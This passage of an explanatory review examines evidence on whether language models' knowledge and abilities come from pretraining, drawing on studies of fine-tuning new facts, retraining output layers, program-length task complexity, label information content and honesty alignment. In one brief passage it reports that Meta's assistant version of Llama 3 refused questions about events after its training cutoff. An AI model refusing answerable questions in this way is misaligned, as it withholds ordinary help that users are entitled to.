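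Their correlations add little to this. For the smaller Llama 3 on maths, total errors correlated almost as strongly with formatting errors (*R*² = 0.93) as with reasoning errors (*R*² = 0.98), and both figures come from only four versions of the model. A drop in reasoning errors also doesn't show where the reasoning came from. The researchers acknowledge that training may have taught the models to apply abilities they already had, which would be surfacing.

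The last experiment was about knowledge. The researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3's pretraining text ended, and wrote two questions about each. One was about the fact itself, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father (Billy Ray Cyrus). The researchers compared the base model with a version they had fine-tuned on older questions that combined facts.

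| How the model learned of the events | Base model: fact / further step | Fine-tuned version: fact / further step |
|---|---|---|
| It did not | 8% / 12% | 32% / 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65% / 37% | 81% / 55% |
| The event in the prompt | 49% / 34% | 86% / 71% |

Fine-tuning can clearly add facts, but a hundred facts are very few, and the hypothesis is only that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining. The scores on the fact itself after fine-tuning also partly measure memory, because the models had trained on those same questions. The base model got only 49% right even with the event in its prompt, so many of its errors must have come from difficulty answering questions rather than from missing facts. False accounts of the event remained a major cause of errors, though earlier practice on older questions reduced them.

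The researchers could not use Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3. It had learned to refuse questions about events after its cutoff, and when they tried to train the refusals away, its behaviour got worse.

### What the last layer can recover

If pretraining already supplies the knowledge, changing a small part of the network should be enough to make an assistant. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues tested this on the output layer, the final matrix that turns the network's last activations into a score for every possible token. They froze the rest of a base model and trained this matrix to match the finished assistant's probabilities. They call whatever this recovers superficial because the retrained model can choose different words but can't combine information from the text in a new way.

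The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that automated judges rated both true and informative.

| Model | Base | URIAL prompt | LIMA's examples | New output layer | Official assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34 | 41 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 23 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 33 | 45 | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 40 | Not reported | 44 | 65 | 74 |

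The new output layer recovered between two thirds and nearly all of the assistant's gain in truthfulness. It recovered almost all of the refusals of harmful requests, but only a quarter to three fifths of the gain in maths. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the model with the new layer set out its working just as the assistant did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

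These truthfulness scores come from 100 questions, so each has a margin of error of about nine points. The output layer was also trained on 717 other TruthfulQA questions, which gave it an advantage over LIMA and URIAL. As with Alpaca in 2023, some of the improvement may come from learning that these questions tend to rest on false assumptions.

A change confined to the top layers can also be large. The roughly 131 million weights in the output layer of the smaller Llama 2 take up 2.1 billion bits at the usual 16 bits each. The top layers also may not be a good place to make changes. In their layer-by-layer study of fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues got worse maths results from training only the top fifth of the layers than from training the middle ones.

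### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the amount of information instead of its location. The task complexity introduced earlier, *C*(*T*_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task *T* with access to a model's weights θ. They call a model (*b*, δ)-adaptable to the task if

*C*(*T*_δ | θ) ≤ *b*,

which means that a program of at most *b* bits is enough. Their version of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that pretrained models are adaptable in this sense to many complex and useful tasks, with a small *b* and a high δ.

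Ideally, they would also measure how much the model itself contributes. That is the difference between the program's length without the model and its length with it:

*I*(*T*_δ ; θ) = *C*(*T*_δ) − *C*(*T*_δ | θ).

But nobody knows how to find the shortest program that solves maths problems without a language model, so they worked only with the second term. To find short programs, they tried three methods that earlier researchers had used to argue that adaptation is superficial.

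| What the program contains | What it does | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt | Puts instructions or solved examples before each question | Shortest programs |
| Compressed training examples | Unpacks them and fine-tunes the model | Medium lengths |
| Additional weights, usually LoRA | Attaches them to the model | Longest programs |

The length includes the Python script and its data, but not standard software libraries or the search that produced the program. The model itself compresses the text, using about −log₂ *p* bits for text to which it gives probability *p*, so examples to which it gives high probability add little to the length.

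Some very short programs worked well. Before adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. The smallest of the researchers' scripts took 2,080 bits, so at least 47% of this program was ordinary code. On translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

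Two related papers also found that small changes can have large effects. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and that a single example was sometimes enough.

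Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program got the smaller Olmo 3 above 1.1% on the maths problems. After pretraining, the best program got it to 67.6%, but was about 5 million bits long. SmolLM3, with three billion parameters, needed a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best score of 58.4%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved scores any further.

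They conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach high scores that pretraining already made possible. This conclusion doesn't fully describe SmolLM3, which scored 82.8% after its developers post-trained it, 24 points more than any of the researchers' programs had achieved with the pretrained model. That training may have brought out abilities that the programs missed, or it may have added new ones.

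The post-training data for both models included material from the training sets of the maths and instruction-following tests. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and they added translation and a test of whether one sentence follows from another to separate out its influence. The pretrained versions also seem to date from before midtraining, in which case the comparison measures the combined effect of midtraining and post-training. SmolLM3's midtraining used 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion for its post-training.

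All of these lengths are upper bounds, and the 6.2 gigabytes is probably a very loose one. It is about the size of SmolLM3 itself, whose three billion weights at 16 bits each take up 48 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. The researchers estimate that the maths training set takes up only about 30 million bits. In principle, a program less than a thousandth as long could contain that data, repeat the training and arrive at the same weights.

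### Replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can accept most of what Raghavendra and colleagues found, because task complexity depends on the target score. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best score. Under the newer definition, a short program only has to bring the model to a high score, and the last few points may take any amount of information. For example, a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single photograph, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 78.4%, only six points more than the program of 4,358 bits did, and much longer programs added little.

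This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can choose a lower target if a short program misses the first one.

They disagree more directly with Chen and colleagues. Retraining the output layer of the smaller Olmo 3 produced neither short programs nor high scores. They also see no reason to count only knowledge that a single linear layer can read. If a short program can bring out an ability by changing the middle of the network, most of the information was already in the model.

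None of the three main tasks measures truthfulness. The maths problems contain the numbers needed to solve them, the translation test compares wording, and the instruction test checks rules such as using only lower-case letters. A model could do well on all three and still repeat popular myths.

### What a thousand labels can carry

An invented example shows how to apply the same kind of accounting to truth. Suppose a base model's activations contain a million features, one of which separates true statements from false ones. Developers have 1,000 statements, each labeled true or false.

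Picking one feature out of a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Each label that rules out half of the remaining features provides one bit, so about 20 well-chosen labels could be enough. A thousand labels would be plenty even if the truth feature were right only 80% of the time. It would match about 800 of them, while an unrelated feature would match about 500. Even the best match among a million unrelated features would agree with only about 580.

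Separate facts need far more information. Specifying one of 365 birthdays takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a million birthdays take about 8.5 million bits. Even if every label carried a full bit, 1,000 labels could convey fewer than 120 birthdays. Most labels would carry much less. For example, learning that someone was not born on 3 May rules out one date in 365 and provides only 0.004 bits. If a model went from guessing to reliably giving a million birthdays after this training, it must already have stored nearly all of them.

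Donoway and colleagues define a measure, excess description length, that captures the difference between learning something general and memorising:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − *n* · *L*_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before training on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. With a perfect truth feature, the model's loss totals about 20 bits while it finds the feature, and it then predicts every label, so the EDL is about 20 bits. If the labels were coin flips, the loss would be one bit per label, both at first sight during training and on new examples afterwards, so the EDL would be zero even if the model had memorised all 1,000 labels.

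They also warn that a yes-or-no label can sometimes provide much more than one bit of information. If only one of a million possible rules predicts "yes" for a statement, a "yes" label identifies that rule and removes all 20 bits of uncertainty. But a learner that considered the rules equally likely would give that label a one-in-a-million chance. On average, a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit.

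### Where the count breaks down

The example assumed that the other features matched the labels only by chance. A feature for what most people believe would match nearly all the labels. If popular belief is wrong about 10 of the 1,000 statements, only those 10 labels distinguish the truth feature from it. If popular belief is never wrong in the training set, another million labels of the same kind would not help. Laubrock's model had a similar problem. It learned to recognise AI-written news from 2,000 correct labels but then got the short chats backwards.

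Counting bits also can't rule out that the training taught the model something new, because the new knowledge could be a short rule. The method for adding whole numbers, for example, takes few bits to describe but gives the answer to any sum. A model could learn it from a modest set of examples and then give far more answers than the labels could list.

The argument holds for facts like birthdays, which don't follow from a rule. It is weaker for calibration and abstention. For example, a model trained on Kapoor and colleagues' thousand graded answers might have learned a new and fairly simple way to use what it already knew.

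The count also covers only the labels, and written answers can hold much more information. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens carried an average of two bits each, they could store about 176,000 birthdays.

Reinforcement learning creates new data during training. Eight attempts at each of Olmo 3's 105,000 prompts would produce 840,000 pass-or-fail grades. Computation can also take the place of additional data. A chess program that starts with only the rules, which take up little space, can become very strong by playing against itself. Computation alone can't reveal a stranger's birthday, but a model that searches the web during training can find it there, and counting labels would miss that information.

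### Varying the data and testing the facts

Two studies from 2025 varied the amount of fine-tuning data and tested models on factual questions. The first measured self-knowledge. Ni, Bi and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right, and compared 1,000 correctness labels with about 560,000. Their method in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) has two stages:

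1. For all 560,000 questions, sample 20 answers and train the model to predict how many will agree with its usual answer. This needs no answer key.
2. For the questions with labels, train it to predict how many of its answers are correct.

The table gives AUROC scores for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Training | Same datasets as in training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
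| Agreement only | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 labels | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 560,000 correctness labels only | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ni and colleagues say that 1,000 labels achieve about 98% of the full result. Guessing scores 0.5, and 1,000 labels still achieve about 95% of the improvement over that. Each label gives the share of 20 answers that were correct, so it has 21 possible values and carries at most 4.4 bits. A thousand labels therefore carry at most 4,400 bits.

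The model therefore needed very little outside information about which answers were right, but it needed a lot of training. The first stage used over half a million questions, and without that stage, using 1,000 labels gave much worse results. The method improved the model's self-knowledge but not its accuracy, because it left the model's answers unchanged.

Ye, Yang and colleagues measured accuracy in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025). They fine-tuned five Llama base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on sets of questions about places that ranged in size from 60 to tens of thousands. They had first sorted the questions by how often the base model completed the fact correctly. They report that accuracy peaked at 240 examples and could be up to 14% worse with 1,920.

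That comparison changes both the number of facts and how often the model got them right, because it compares 1,920 facts that the model never got right with 240 that it got right between a quarter and half of the time. The table shows results for each kind of fact separately, using the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each cell gives accuracy after 240 examples and then after 1,920.

| How often the base model got the training facts right | Questions about places | Other subjects |
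|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% → 45.0% | 52.4% → 49.4% |
| Up to 25% | 58.0% → 52.4% | 51.7% → 52.4% |
| 25–50% | 59.3% → 58.8% | 55.4% → 54.0% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% → 57.7% | 55.2% → 53.8% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% → 55.2% | 50.7% → 51.7% |

More data did serious harm only when the facts were unfamiliar, which agrees with what Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024. It helped slightly when the facts were the best-known ones. Larger datasets also meant more training. Each model made one pass through the data in batches of eight, so it updated its weights 30 times for 240 examples and 240 times for 1,920. Stopping early might have prevented some of the damage. The experiments covered only short questions and supervised fine-tuning. No one seems to have done a comparable test of a whole post-training run, including preference training and reinforcement learning.

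Ye and colleagues also undid part of the training. In the model trained on 1,920 facts it had never got right, they restored the 20% of weights that had changed most to their original values. This reversed over 90% of the total change in the weights, but accuracy on places rose from 45.0% to 54.8%. Most of the change was therefore unnecessary, and the model still had many of the facts it seemed to have lost. But when they restored 60% of the weights, accuracy fell to 1.5%, so some of the smaller changes were essential.
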